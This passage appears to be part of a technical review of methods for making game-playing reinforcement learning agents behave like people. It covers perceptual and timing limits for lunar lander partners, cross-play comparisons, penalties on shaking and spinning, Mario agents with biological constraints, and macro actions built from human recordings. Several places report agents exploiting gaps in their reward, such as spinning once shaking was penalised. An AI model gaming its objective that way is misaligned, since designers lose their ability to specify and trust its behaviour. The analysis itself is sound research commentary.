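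Simmons and colleagues give the combined delay as 140 to 190 milliseconds, which leaves out *τ*. They call *μ* the mean, but if they used *μ* in the standard way, their partners' average delays are 180 to 230 milliseconds.

The range of 80 to 110 milliseconds comes from the Model Human Processor, an engineering model of a computer user that Card, Moran and Newell published in 1983. It treats a person as three processors, for perceiving, deciding and moving, each with its own cycle time. Simmons and colleagues take 110 milliseconds as the time for perceiving and deciding together. MIT's *Lecture 5 Efficiency* gives 100 milliseconds for perception alone and at least 240 for the full loop, of which movement takes 70. By those figures, perceiving and deciding take about 170 milliseconds, which is longer than the partners take.

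### Changes too small to notice

Weber's law holds that the smallest change a person can detect in a stimulus is a constant proportion of that stimulus. Simmons and colleagues apply it to the craft's horizontal speed, vertical speed and tilt. For each one, the program stores the value the partner last registered and keeps showing it to the partner until the true value differs from it by a detectable amount.

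Suppose a partner can detect a change in speed of 9 per cent, and last registered a descent at 0.50 in the game's units. Its threshold is 0.09 × 0.50 = 0.045. The main engine then slows the craft by 0.01 per frame. The partner still perceives 0.50 while the true speed falls to 0.49, 0.48, 0.47 and 0.46. At 0.45 the difference of 0.05 exceeds the threshold, and the perceived speed drops to 0.45. The partner therefore notices the braking after five frames, or 100 milliseconds, plus its processing delay.

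The speed threshold never drops below 0.02. If it were strictly a percentage of the speed, the partner could detect ever smaller changes as the craft slowed, which would give it superhuman precision just before landing. *How does the human visual system compare the speeds* supports having a floor. It reports that people discriminate speeds worst when the speeds are low, and that the smallest proportional difference they can detect is roughly constant only over a range of higher speeds.

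The rule for tilt departs further from Weber's law. Its threshold is *w* × (|*θ*| + 1), where *θ* is the last registered tilt in radians and *w* is between 4.5 and 8 per cent. The program halves the threshold within 10 degrees of vertical or horizontal and quarters it within 2 degrees, because people are more sensitive to rotation there. With *w* = 6.25 per cent and a tilt of 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees), Weber's law alone would give a threshold of 0.36 degrees. The formula gives 3.9 degrees, which the program halves to 2.0. The percentage comes from experiments on how people judge angles, but about nine tenths of this threshold comes from the added 1, which the designers chose.

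The partners may also bypass these filters. Simmons and colleagues acknowledge that the partner receives the craft's turning rate unfiltered, so a network with memory could add up the turns to recover the tilt. The craft's position is also unfiltered, and such a network could calculate the craft's speed from two successive positions.

### Memory and the population of partners

A partner that sees the game late has to estimate what has happened since. The lander partners do this with a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers called the *hidden state* from one frame to the next, whereas the Melee agents use a separate predictive model. Training determines what the network stores in the hidden state, such as how the craft was moving a moment ago. The partner also receives the side-thruster input currently in effect, since a person can feel which key they are holding, but not the time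 left in its refractory period.

Simmons and colleagues compare the hidden state to human working memory but do not hold it to human limits. Psychologists have measured those limits, and MIT's lecture gives estimates of about seven items or about four, which fade within seconds or tens of seconds unless the person rehearses them.

To make a population, the program draws a separate *μ* for each partner's three delays, and a number *p* between 0 and 1 for its eyesight. The value of *p* sets both percentages:

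*w* for tilt = 0.045 + 0.035*p*

*w* for speed = 0.07 + 0.04*p*

A partner that judges tilt well therefore also judges speed well. Each partner learns to fly the whole craft alone under its own limits, so it can adapt its flying to them. It then stops learning, and in the shared game only its choices for the side thrusters take effect. The teaming agent has no human limits and starts with most of the network of an agent that can already fly. It plays each game with one of the 45 partners, chosen at random.

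### Do the partners fly like people?

Simmons and colleagues tested the partners in a small pilot. Twenty members and colleagues of their department, all new to the game, flew the whole craft alone ten times. Forty-five constrained and 45 unconstrained agents flew from the same ten starting positions.

| Average | People | Constrained agents | Unconstrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side-thruster press | 299 ms | 280 ms | 47 ms |
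| Length of a main-engine press | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.94 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Share of time with no control active | 45% | 31% | 45% |
| Time to correct a tilt | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |
| Score | 77 | 109 | 286 |

The researchers combined 22 such features into one measure, the *energy distance*. It is twice the average difference between a person and an agent, minus both the average difference between two people and the average difference between two agents. It is zero if the groups have the same distribution. The distance from the human group was 4.12 for the constrained agents and 7.41 for the unconstrained agents. Two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart, and between 0.57 and 3.03 apart in 95 per cent of the splits. The limits therefore made the agents considerably more human-like, but the agents still differed from people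 more than one group of people would differ from another.

The 131-millisecond time to correct a tilt is odd because it is shorter than even the lowest average delay in the design. Timing starts when the craft tilts past 0.1 radians, so the constrained agents must often have sent the correction before they could see the craft reach that angle. They could have anticipated the tilt from the unfiltered turning rate, which would explain why delayed observations did not make their corrections slow.

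The agents also had much more practice than the people. They trained for up to 2.5 million frames, about 14 hours of continuous flying, while each person played ten short games. Some people landed consistently and others hardly ever, so the human scores had a standard deviation of 211 points, compared with 50 for the constrained agents. The average scores are close, but the population of partners includes no agent that can't land the craft.

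### Do they make better teammates?

No reported experiment has yet paired a person with any of the teaming agents. Simmons and colleagues compared them with three baselines by *cross-play*, in which each agent flies with artificial partners it did not train with. The baselines were FCP; population-based training (PBT), in which each agent in a group of 46 learns with the other 45; and multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which two agents learn together from scratch. The researchers trained ten agents by each method and paired them with new partners from all four sources.

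They report that agents trained with constrained partners improved when they moved to unfamiliar kinds of partner, from 203 points to 267, while PBT agents fell from 278 to 243 and FCP agents from 280 to 233. They conclude that theirs are the only agents whose performance doesn't depend on how their training partners came about. But every agent did worst with the constrained partners, and these count as unfamiliar for all the agents except the ones that trained with them. The published averages and differences allow us to separate them out:

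| Agent trained by | With its own kind of partner | With constrained partners | With the other unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained partners | 203 | 203 | 267 |
| PBT | 278 | 193 | 268 |
| FCP | 280 | 183 | 258 |
| MARL | 243 | 174 | 247 |

Without the constrained partners, the PBT agents lose only about 10 points on unfamiliar partners and the FCP agents about 22. Simmons and colleagues warn that the changes are not directly comparable. When they restricted each comparison to partners unfamiliar to both agents, their agent scored about the same as PBT and FCP and 27.5 points higher than MARL.

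The constrained partners are the most human-like in the experiment, and with them the new agent beat FCP by 21 points. This is only weak support for the method, because the agent had trained with partners of this kind and the 95 per cent interval for its lead runs from 0.1 to 43.7. Its lead over PBT could be due to chance. The planned study should be much more informative, because 100 people will each play 20 games with every kind of teaming agent.

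Simmons and colleagues also did not report removing the limits one at a time. The pilot compares agents with all the limits to agents with none, so we can't tell which limits matter. For example, the refractory period may account for most of the drop in presses per second, and the Weber filters may have very little effect if the network can recover the information they obscure.

### Measured limits and chosen ones

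Taking limits from psychology experiments, which had nothing to do with the game, allows a proper test of whether the bot resembles people. If designers instead guess at a limit and adjust it until the bot looks right, the resemblance is no surprise. The agent's side-thruster presses last 280 milliseconds, close to the human 299. No rule sets that length, and only the first 80 milliseconds follow directly from the minimum, so the match is a real success. It would be more convincing if the researchers had fixed every detail in advance, but they revised the constraints over several rounds and do not report the earlier agents, so they may have done some fitting by eye.

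Measured values also leave a designer with a wide choice. Card and Newell's 1981 version of the model gave the motor processor a typical cycle of 100 milliseconds, with a range of 70 to 360, while MIT's lecture gives 70. For the task of pressing a key if two symbols match, they calculated a typical time of 400 milliseconds, with a range of 170 to 900. They intended the model as an approximation for engineers, and ran calculations for a "Slowman" and a "Fastman" to see whether the uncertainty affected a result. The lander partners cover a much narrower range. Simmons and colleagues use speed thresholds of 7 to 11 per cent, but *The detection of motion in the peripheral visual field* reported about 6 per cent under the best conditions.

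A human limit measured accurately in a laboratory can also be wrong for a game, as happened with reaction times in Quake III. A person flying a lander for the first time has to watch speed, tilt and position at once, which is harder than judging one of them alone in a laboratory.

Designers have no measurement for deciding which limits to include. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026), for instance, models a different limit, the number of steps a person takes when reasoning about what a partner will do.

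People also differ in what they want. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a player who dislikes onions makes tomato soup in *Overcooked*, although it takes many extra moves. An FCP agent trained only with partners who make onion soup spoils the plan. Giving those partners slower reactions or poorer eyesight would not have prepared the agent for this player, because a slow cook who wants the highest score still chooses onions. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) tries to capture human behaviour by training a model on people's games, which again have to be collected.

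The lander pilot contains a small example of the same kind. People favoured one side thruster over the other, with an imbalance of 0.34 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.17 for the unconstrained agents and 0.10 for the constrained ones. The limits on timing and perception made the agents' thruster use more even and less like people's.

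## Penalties for shaking, spinning and other behaviour people do not show

The lander partners used the game's original reward, with limits on what they could perceive and do. A designer can also change the reward so that the agent loses points for behaviour that people avoid. An early project on a Mario game combined such penalties with limits on perception and action.

In *生物学的制約の導入によるビデオゲームエージェントの「人間らしい」振舞いの自動獲得* ("Automatic acquisition of human-like behaviour in video game agents by introducing biological constraints"), Fujii, Sato and colleagues (2014) used *Infinite Mario Bros.*, a clone of Nintendo's platform game with endless generated levels. They gave a learning agent four *biological constraints* rather than rules for human-like play. The constraints were errors in perception and movement, delay, fatigue, and a need to balance practice against new challenges. They had already described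 the method in a 2013 conference paper.

*Video Game Agents with Human-like Behavior using the Deep Q-Network* (Morita and Hosobe, 2023) places three bodily constraints on its agent. The program adds normally distributed noise to the agent's observations and delays them by a few frames. To model fatigue, it subtracts some reward every time the agent changes the keys it is pressing. The noise and delay are interface constraints, while the fatigue constraint penalises behaviour.

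Viewers found the constrained agents more human-like, according to KAKEN, Japan's database of research grants. *Learning Human-like Behaviors using NeuroEvolution with Statistical Penalties* (Phuc, Kanazawa and Ikeda, 2017) reports that a version that planned its path with a search algorithm was rated more human-like than expert human players. As with the BotPrize ratings, a higher score than people received does not mean that the agent behaved more like a person than they did.

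Tan, Tan and Shim (2014), in *Learning believable game agents using sensor noise and action histogram*, also added noise to a car's sensors in a racing game to imitate errors of judgement, but they let evolution choose the noise parameters. They made resemblance to human key presses another objective, measured with two kinds of histogram. An action histogram counts how often a driver makes each input, and an action sequence histogram counts how often particular inputs follow one another. For example, two drivers might both steer left half the time and right half the time, but one switches at every decision while the other holds left through a long bend and then right through the next. Their sequence histograms would be very different even though their action histograms would be identical.

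The cars with evolved noise became more believable without losing performance in training, and they drove well on four unfamiliar tracks. The 58 people surveyed found them more believable than a car evolved for performance alone. That is a fairly weak baseline, and the result doesn't show whether anyone would have thought a human was driving.

### Why agents shake and spin

*Towards Human-Like RL* (Ho, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) addresses agents' habits of jerking the view rapidly from left to right and spinning on the spot in three-dimensional games. Both appeared in Banana Collector, a simple game in which an agent earns a point for each yellow banana and loses one for each blue banana. The agent scored well, but its movements unsettled human players.

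Ho and colleagues suggest that shaking and spinning help an agent search for bananas, because it sees only what is in front of it and turning reveals more of them. Turning that often would tire a person, but it has no downside for the agent.

This explanation doesn't cover every case. In a laser-tag game, an agent with no penalty shook and spun a lot early in training but had mostly stopped by the end. If these movements had helped it win, training should have kept them. Some of the shaking is probably left over from the random actions an agent starts with.

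### Turning the behaviour into a number

To measure shaking, Ho and colleagues look at the last *w* turning actions, each of which is left, right or nothing. They count one reversal whenever a left follows a right or the other way round, ignoring any pauses in between. The shaking cost is

*C*ₛₕ = reversals / (*w* − 1)

The window holds eight actions, so it can contain at most seven reversals. The sequence left, right, nothing, left, left, right, nothing, nothing contains three, so its cost is 3/7, or 0.43. The game runs at 50 frames a second, so if the agent acts on every fourth frame, the window covers about two thirds of a second.

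The spinning cost, *C*ₛₚ, is 1 whenever the agent completes a full turn in one direction and 0 otherwise. The total cost at time *t* is

*C*(*t*) = *C*ₛₕ(*t*) + *α* *C*ₛₚ(*t*)

Here *α* sets how much spinning counts relative to shaking. Ho and colleagues set it to 1 for simplicity.

These definitions leave gaps. An agent that turns 350 degrees to the left and then 350 degrees back has not spun by this measure and has made only one reversal. In Banana Collector, an agent can also jerk forwards and backwards without penalty.

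### Lowering the cost while keeping the score

The simplest method subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward, but then the designer has to find the right multiple. *Constrained reinforcement learning* lets the designer set a limit instead. In its usual form, the problem is

maximise *J*ᵥ(*π*) subject to *J*꜀(*π*) ≤ *τ*

where *π* is the policy, *J*ᵥ its expected total reward, *J*꜀ its expected total cost and *τ* the highest cost allowed. Both totals count later amounts for less. A *Lagrangian* method combines the two parts into one quantity, *J*ᵥ − *λ*(*J*꜀ − *τ*). The multiplier *λ* rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below it, so the penalty adjusts itself.

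Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, recommend this approach for video game characters. A designer can state several limits, and the method finds a weight for each. They argue that the usual alternative, adjusting the reward by hand, takes several rounds and risks the agent exploiting flaws in the reward.

Ho and colleagues reversed the problem:

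minimise *J*꜀(*π*) subject to *J*ᵥ(*π*) ≥ *V*ₜₕ

Their reason is that a designer rarely knows in advance how much shaking a game requires. If the limit on shaking is too strict, the agent may stop learning. It is easier to specify how well the agent has to play. They suggest first training an agent without penalties, then setting the threshold *V*ₜₕ to 80 per cent of its best performance.

They then form an *augmented Lagrangian*, which adds a squared term to the ordinary one:

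*L* = *J*꜀ + *λ*(*V*ₜₕ − *J*ᵥ + *z*²) + (*μ*/2)(*V*ₜₕ − *J*ᵥ + *z*²)²

The term *z*² absorbs any surplus above the threshold. If the policy scores 3 points more than it needs, *z*² can equal 3 and the brackets become zero. If it falls short, *z*² cannot help, and both terms increase *L*. The number *μ* sets how sharply the squared term grows. Choosing the best *z* for each policy leaves

*J*꜀ + (1/2*μ*)[max(0, *λ* + *μ*(*V*ₜₕ − *J*ᵥ))² − *λ*²]

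As long as each training step changes the policy only slightly, minimising this is approximately the same as maximising *J*ᵥ − *Λ* *J*꜀, with

*Λ* = 1 / [*λ* + *μ*(*V*ₜₕ − *J*ᵥ)]

*Λ* is the weight on the cost, and *J*ᵥ here is the performance of the policy before the step. With *λ* = 1, *μ* = 0.5 and a threshold of 16 points, the weight is 0.11 when the agent scores 0, 1 when it scores 16 and 2 when it scores 17. At 18 the denominator reaches zero, so the program has to set a minimum value for it. Whenever the policy has settled, the program adds *μ*(*V*ₜₕ − *J*ᵥ) to *λ*, but never lets *λ* fall below zero. An agent that stays below the threshold therefore gets a lighter penalty over time.

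Ho and colleagues also tested a simpler version that replaces this fraction with an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid:

*Λ* = *W* / (1 + e^(−(*V*ₐᵥ₉ − *V*ₜₕ)/*h*))

*V*ₐᵥ₉ is the average score over the last ten games, *W* is the maximum weight and *h* determines how gradually the weight rises. At each step, the program subtracts *Λ* × *C*(*t*) from the reward. The weight adapts, but the designer still has to choose *W* and *h*.

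### A fixed weight and an adaptive one

In this invented case, an agent without penalties eventually scores 20, so the threshold is 16. Let *W* = 1 and *h* = 2. A beginner can stand still or play clumsily, and an expert can play shakily or calmly.

| Behaviour | Points | Cost | Value at fixed weight 0.1 | Value at fixed weight 1 | Value at adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner, standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
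| Beginner, clumsy play | 2 | 10 | 1 | −8 | 2.0 |
| Expert, shaky play | 20 | 10 | 19 | 10 | 11.2 |
| Expert, calm play | 18 | 1 | 17.9 | 17 | 17.1 |

At a fixed weight of 1, the beginner does best by standing still, so it may never become an expert. At 0.1 it keeps playing, but once it is an expert it prefers the shaky style. No other fixed weight works, because it would have to be below 0.2 for the beginner to keep playing and above 0.22 for the expert to prefer a calmer style.

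The adaptive penalty weight is about 0.0003 when the average score is near 0, so a beginner agent can practise almost without penalty. At an average of 20, the weight is 0.88 and calm play becomes the better choice. The average then drops to 18 and the weight to 0.73, which is still high enough to keep the agent playing calmly.

The method can fail if a game requires the agent to look around. Suppose calm play earns only 5 points and the designer sets *W* to 2. At an average score of 20, the weight is 1.76, which makes calm play worth 3.2 and shaky play 2.4, so the agent stops shaking. Its average then falls to 5, the weight drops almost to zero, and the agent starts shaking again.

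### What happened in the games

Ho and colleagues trained four agents in Banana Collector, three times each for a million steps. One had no penalty, one had a penalty with a fixed weight of 1, and two had penalties with adaptive weights, one set by the fraction and the other by the sigmoid. The agent without a penalty collected the most reward and generally shook and spun the most. Both adaptive agents collected slightly less reward, shook much less and hardly spun at all.

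The agent with the fixed weight had the lowest score. It almost never shook, but by the end of training it spun about as much as the agent without a penalty. It may have spun to look around because spinning was penalised less than shaking. In the paper's illustration, a full turn takes five actions, so continuous spinning incurs a penalty of 0.2 per action, while shaking at every action incurs up to 1.

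Eight people also played 80 games for comparison, and all four agents outscored them. The agent whose weight followed the fraction shook about as much as people did, and both adaptive agents spun almost as little as people, who hardly spun at all. Ho and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge whether the agents looked human, so the comparison covers only how much they shook and spun.

They also tested the sigmoid version in four games from DeepMind Lab, a set of first-person environments, for about 100 million frames each. It reduced shaking and spinning almost to zero in all four. In a game of collecting objects and a puzzle with keys and doors, it scored about as well as the agent without a penalty, and in laser tag all the agents kept improving. But in a water maze, where the agent has to find a hidden platform and remember its location, the adaptive agent did better than the one with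 a fixed weight but worse than the one without a penalty, and its score kept rising and falling. Ho and colleagues' explanation is much the same as in the invented case: a high score increases the penalty, so the agent stops looking around and can no longer find the platform.

Lin, a co-author of that paper, later tested penalties in 14 DeepMind Lab games. One set of agents had penalties for shaking and spinning. Another had a penalty for loops, which required no definition of either movement. A program sorted what the agent saw into a limited number of discrete states, and the agent lost reward if it returned to a state it had visited in the previous eight steps. Staying in the same state cost nothing. Seven of the games show the range of results:

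| Game | Cost, no penalty | Score, no penalty | Cost, shaking and spinning penalty | Score, shaking and spinning penalty | Cost, loop penalty | Score, loop penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting good objects | 105.4 | 6.1 | 16.3 | 7.4 | 59.4 | 6.5 |
| Choosing the non-matching object | 35.5 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 33.0 | 5.0 |
| Water maze | 201.3 | 25.3 | 13.4 | 26.6 | 60.5 | 27.0 |
| Keys and doors | 65.6 | 23.9 | 1.1 | 19.5 | 17.0 | 30.0 |
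| Laser tag, three opponents | 285.1 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 117.5 | −0.2 |
| Finding goals | 170.3 | 93.6 | 1.5 | 39.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
| Sky maze | 109.3 | 16.6 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

In all 14 games, the penalty reduced measured shaking and spinning by 84 to 99.9 per cent. The score rose in five games and fell in nine. In four of those nine it fell by more than 20 per cent, which is more than Ho and colleagues' threshold is meant to allow. The movements had apparently been useless or harmful in the games where the score rose. When the score fell sharply, either the agent needed the movements or the penalty discouraged it from exploring. Performance in the water maze didn't suffer this time, perhaps because Lin used a different training algorithm and probably trained for less time.

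The loop penalty was less thorough, reducing the cost by 7 to 99 per cent. But if the cost counts shaking and spinning, as seems likely, the loop penalty reduced them even though its designer had not specified either behaviour. The largest reduction came in the sky maze, where the score also dropped to zero. An agent that stands still never shakes or incurs the loop penalty, so a low cost alone does not show human-like play.

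*The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (2025) says that designers who limit an agent's attention have to find suitable limits for each game, and that these limits may make the agent less effective.

### Defining human-like behaviour by what it excludes

Lin gives a philosophical reason for using penalties. Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that board games, card games and ball games share no single feature, only overlapping similarities, like members of a family. Lin argues that the same is true of human behaviour. Players differ in skill, taste and purpose, so a designer who copies one person's behaviour may contradict the equally human behaviour of another.

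Some behaviour falls outside all these overlapping groups. Nobody plays a shooter while whipping the view from side to side many times a second, and people immediately recognise such movements as unnatural. Lin therefore proposes a *negative definition*, which rules out what is plainly not human and leaves the agent free to choose among the rest. UT^2's action filters also ruled out certain moves, but they blocked them outright, whereas a penalty lets the agent make a move if it gains enough from it.

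Phuc and colleagues' measurements support the premise that people vary. They asked five people to play the same Mario levels three times, first freely, then collecting as many coins as possible, and then as fast as possible. They also measured a search-based agent and a neural network evolved to score well. The figures are percentages of the maximum possible in a level.

| Measure | People, free play | People, coins | People, speed | Search agent | Evolved agent |
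|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing no button | 8.1 | 19.2 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pressing left | 3.9 | 13.6 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| On the ground | 21.6 | 42.5 | 10.9 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Changing action | 33.3 | 61.1 | 20.0 | 12.0 | 27.5 |
| Time spent | 42.9 | 81.4 | 26.1 | 14.2 | 33.2 |

People changed their action about three times as often when collecting coins as when in a hurry, so no single rate would describe human play. But they stood still some of the time under every instruction, and neither agent ever did, so a list of inhuman behaviour could reasonably include never pausing.

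Defining human-like behaviour by what people do not do works best for physical habits, because every player's hands tire. Lin also discusses mental habits, such as caution about losses, and social ones, such as taking turns. For these, he mostly suggests adding human tendencies to the agent, which requires some idea of how people do behave.

### Inhuman behaviour that nobody listed

An agent that is not allowed to shake can look for another advantage that the designer failed to exclude. The agent with the fixed weight kept spinning even though spinning was on the list of penalised behaviours.

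Morita and Hosobe found a similar problem when they applied Fujii's constraints to a stronger learner. The original agents used Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation. Morita and Hosobe also used a deep Q-network, which makes these estimates with a neural network. Even with noise, delay and fatigue, this agent played so well that it still looked mechanical, for example when it calmly defeated a crowd of enemies. Morita and Hosobe therefore added a constraint called *confusion*, which increases the delay from four frames to six and strengthens the noise when many objects surround Mario.

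Ten people watched one clip of each agent, about 20 seconds long, and rated it from 1 to 7.

| Constraints | Q-learning, human-likeness | Q-learning, skill | Deep Q-network, human-likeness | Deep Q-network, skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| Noise, delay, fatigue | 4.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| The same with confusion | 3.6 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 4.7 |

Viewers rated a human player 5.4 for human-likeness and 3.8 for skill. Confusion helped the stronger agent but, if anything, made the weaker one less convincing. With one clip per agent and ten viewers, small differences mean little, but the ratings suggest that constraints that suit one learner may not suit another. Viewers no longer complained about the crowds of enemies, but one now found it unnatural that Mario rarely stopped.

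A list of penalised behaviours can be useful before it is complete. The deep Q-network's rating rose from 1.7 to 4.3, and the designers learned from each complaint what to add next. Broad penalties can also cover behaviour that nobody mentioned. For example, a penalty on loops would probably also apply to an agent that jerks forwards and backwards.

In theory, Ho and colleagues' formulation would also remove the incentive to replace shaking with some other trick, because the agent gains nothing by scoring above the threshold. But the program they ran still maximises the score minus the weighted cost, so the incentive remains. Defining human-like behaviour by listing what people do not do therefore requires someone to keep watching the agent, and gives no indication of when the list is long enough.

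### Human behaviour that a penalty forbids

A penalty may also suppress behaviour that people do show. Players sometimes spin round when they are lost or hear a noise behind them, and an agent that never did so would also look odd. Ho and colleagues accept that people occasionally shake and spin, and designed their method to allow a few violations. However, how much an agent still shakes and spins depends on how much the game requires it, not on how often people do it, so in a game where shaking has no use, the agent will learn to stop completely.

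Phuc and colleagues' answer was to penalise only unusual amounts. For each of eight measures, they took the human mean *m* and standard deviation *σ* from free play. An agent with the value *x* pays

- (*m* − *σ* − *x*)² if *x* is below *m* − *σ*
- (*x* − *m* − *σ*)² if *x* is above *m* + *σ*
- nothing in between

People changed their action 33.3 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 14.1, so an agent that changes its action between 19.2 and 47.4 per cent of the time receives no penalty. The search agent changed its action 12.0 per cent of the time, so its penalty would be (0.192 − 0.120)², or about 0.005. During evolution, the program multiplies each penalty by a weight and subtracts the total from the score.

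Sixteen people compared videos and rated human-likeness from 1 to 5. The evolved agent's average rose from 2.66 without penalties to 3.41 with them, still about 0.77 below the human players' average. Its skill rating did not fall.

The penalised agent pressed left more often, 5.2 per cent of the time, but it still never stood still. The formula may be partly responsible. People pressed nothing 8.1 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 5.7, so an agent that never pauses is only 2.4 percentage points below the permitted range. Squared, that gives a penalty of 0.0006 before weighting, which a higher score easily outweighs. The agent also pressed useless or contradictory combinations of buttons 9.9 per cent of the time, above the upper limit of 7.0 and up from 1.2 per cent without penalties.

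The permitted ranges can also exclude people. The average person collecting coins falls clearly outside six of the eight, including those for standing still, changing action and time spent. A designer would therefore need separate ranges for different aims, and perhaps for different situations. An agent could also stand still for the right share of a level but stop at random moments. One of Morita and Hosobe's viewers, by contrast, liked the human player for seeming to stop and think about the next move.

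A modest improvement would be to return to the usual constrained problem and set the limit *τ* from human recordings. Ho and colleagues rejected that form because designers don't know how much shaking to allow, but their own 80 recorded games provide a figure for Banana Collector. An agent could then shake no more than people do in that game. In the water maze, people might turn to look around more often, and the limit would then be higher.

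This remedy needs human data to set the limit on a behaviour, so it loses part of the appeal of defining human-likeness by what people do not do. *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026) divides the field into methods that penalise unnatural behaviour and methods that learn from human data. A penalty with a measured human range belongs to both. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (2025), Guo, Chen and colleagues call such penalties effective but laborious to design by hand. The group, three of whom had worked on the shaking and spinning costs, used recordings of human movement instead.

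## Building actions out of recorded human movement

Guo and colleagues trained an agent for reward but let it choose only from human-like movements. Their method, *macro action quantization* (MAQ), cuts recordings of people into short sequences of actions and compresses them into a small numbered set. The agent then learns which number to choose in each situation. This is an interface constraint, like a cap on actions, but the allowed movements come from recordings instead of a designer's list.

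Guo and colleagues tested MAQ on a simulated hand that can move in 24 independent ways. The four tasks are to open a door, hammer in a nail, turn a pen to a target angle and carry a ball to a target position. For each task, people had recorded 25 successful demonstrations by operating the hand remotely. They trained on 22 of these demonstrations and kept three for testing.

### From recordings to a codebook

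A macro action here is a sequence of *H* consecutive actions, with *H* set to 8 or 9 in the main experiments. To collect them, the program slides a window of *H* steps along each recording, one step at a time, and stores each window with the state in which it begins. People took 451 steps on average to hammer in the nail, and a recording of that length contains 443 overlapping windows of nine steps.

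This produces thousands of slightly different windows, which the program has to group around a few typical examples. A *codebook* is a numbered list of such examples. Similarly, a paint shop that stocks 16 colours can describe any wall by the number of the closest colour. This loses the exact shade, but the customer has only 16 options to consider.

MAQ learns its codebook with a VQ-VAE, a type of neural network. An encoder turns a state and a macro action into a list of numbers, *e*. The program then finds the codebook entry *e*ₖ closest to *e*. A decoder is trained to reconstruct the original macro action from that entry and the state.

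Suppose each list has two numbers instead of the real 256. The entries are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the encoder turns a recorded movement into (3, 1). The squared distances to the entries are 10, 2 and 18, so the program replaces the movement with entry 2, the closest.

Training minimises the sum of three errors:

- ‖*m* − *m̃*‖², the difference between the recorded macro action *m* and the reconstruction *m̃*
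- ‖*e* − *e*ₖ‖², which moves the codebook entry towards the encoder's output
- 0.25‖*e* − *e*ₖ‖², which moves the encoder's output towards the entry

The codebook has 8 or 16 entries, depending on the learning algorithm. They start without any meaning and gradually settle where the recorded movements cluster. Because the decoder also receives the state, the same entry can produce different movements, such as a wide grasp when the hand is far from the door handle and a narrow one when it is close.

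### Learning which entry to choose

Reinforcement learning then proceeds almost as usual. The policy observes the state and picks a number, the decoder turns it into eight or nine actions, and the hand carries them out before the policy observes the state again. The reward for each choice is the sum of the rewards from those steps. In an episode of 200 steps, the policy makes about 22 choices instead of 200.

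Guo and colleagues suggest that macro actions built from recorded human movement could also slow agents down in real-time strategy games, without a hand-designed delay. They would limit how often an agent makes decisions, but the agent could still respond on the next step to an event that occurs just before a macro action ends, so a minimum reaction time would need a separate rule.

HiMAQ, the hierarchical version, adds a second codebook. In *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization*, Luqman and colleagues argue that a single codebook entry for a whole macro action loses too much detail. Reaching for an object, for example, involves a broad approach, fine finger alignment and controlled contact.

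The encoder's output maps to the nearest of up to 64 *subaction* entries, which in turn maps to the nearest of 8 or 16 *action* entries. Training fits the action entries to the subaction entries instead of directly to the encoder's outputs, which is meant to cover the recorded movements more closely. The policy chooses a subaction, but the decoder receives only the nearest action entry, so 64 subactions still produce at most 16 different movements in any given state.

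### Two measures of similarity

*Dynamic time warping* (DTW) compares two sequences after stretching or compressing them in time to match as closely as possible. Suppose a person's hand passes through positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 3 and an agent's through 0, 0, 1, 2, 3. Compared step by step, the positions differ by 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3. DTW can match both of the agent's zeros to the person's single zero, and both of the person's threes to the agent's single three. The distance is then 0, because the agent made the same movement slightly later. It would also be 0 if the agent passed through the same positions at twice the speed, so DTW on positions alone would not detect superhuman speed.

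The *Wasserstein distance* compares how often each value occurs, regardless of order. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. If a person's hand spends half its time at position 0 and half at 2, while an agent's spends half at 0 and half at 4, half of the distribution has to move 2 units, so the distance is 1. Opening a door through positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and closing it through 3, 2, 1, 0 have a Wasserstein distance of 0 but a DTW distance of 8.

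Guo and colleagues calculated both measures for states and for actions, and converted them to scores:

score = 1 − (agent's distance − human distance) / (random agent's distance − human distance)

All distances are to the three test recordings, and the human distance is the distance between those recordings. An agent that moves at random scores 0, and one that is further from the recordings than a random agent scores below 0.

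### How well the agents did

Both teams combined their methods with three learning algorithms. SAC learns only from its own attempts, IQL trains on the recordings before it begins trial and error, and RLPD mixes recordings with its own attempts throughout training. The figures are averages over the four tasks, and the DTW scores are for states.

| Algorithm | Success, alone | Success, MAQ | Success, HiMAQ | DTW score, alone | DTW score, MAQ | DTW score, HiMAQ |
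|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 14% | 39% | 68% | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| SAC | 19% | 28% | 32% | −0.50 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| RLPD | 68% | 52% | 61% | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

Plain imitation succeeded 11 per cent of the time and scored 0.16. RLPD also used human recordings but scored only 0.11 without macro actions. An agent can evidently use human data to find rewards without moving like a person.

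Most of MAQ's gain in similarity to human behaviour came from restricting the agent to a few human-like actions at a time, not from using longer macro actions. With RLPD, MAQ scored 0.46 for similarity when macro actions lasted a single step and 0.56 when they lasted nine. The longer sequences mainly helped the agent complete the tasks, raising its success rate from 25 to 52 per cent.

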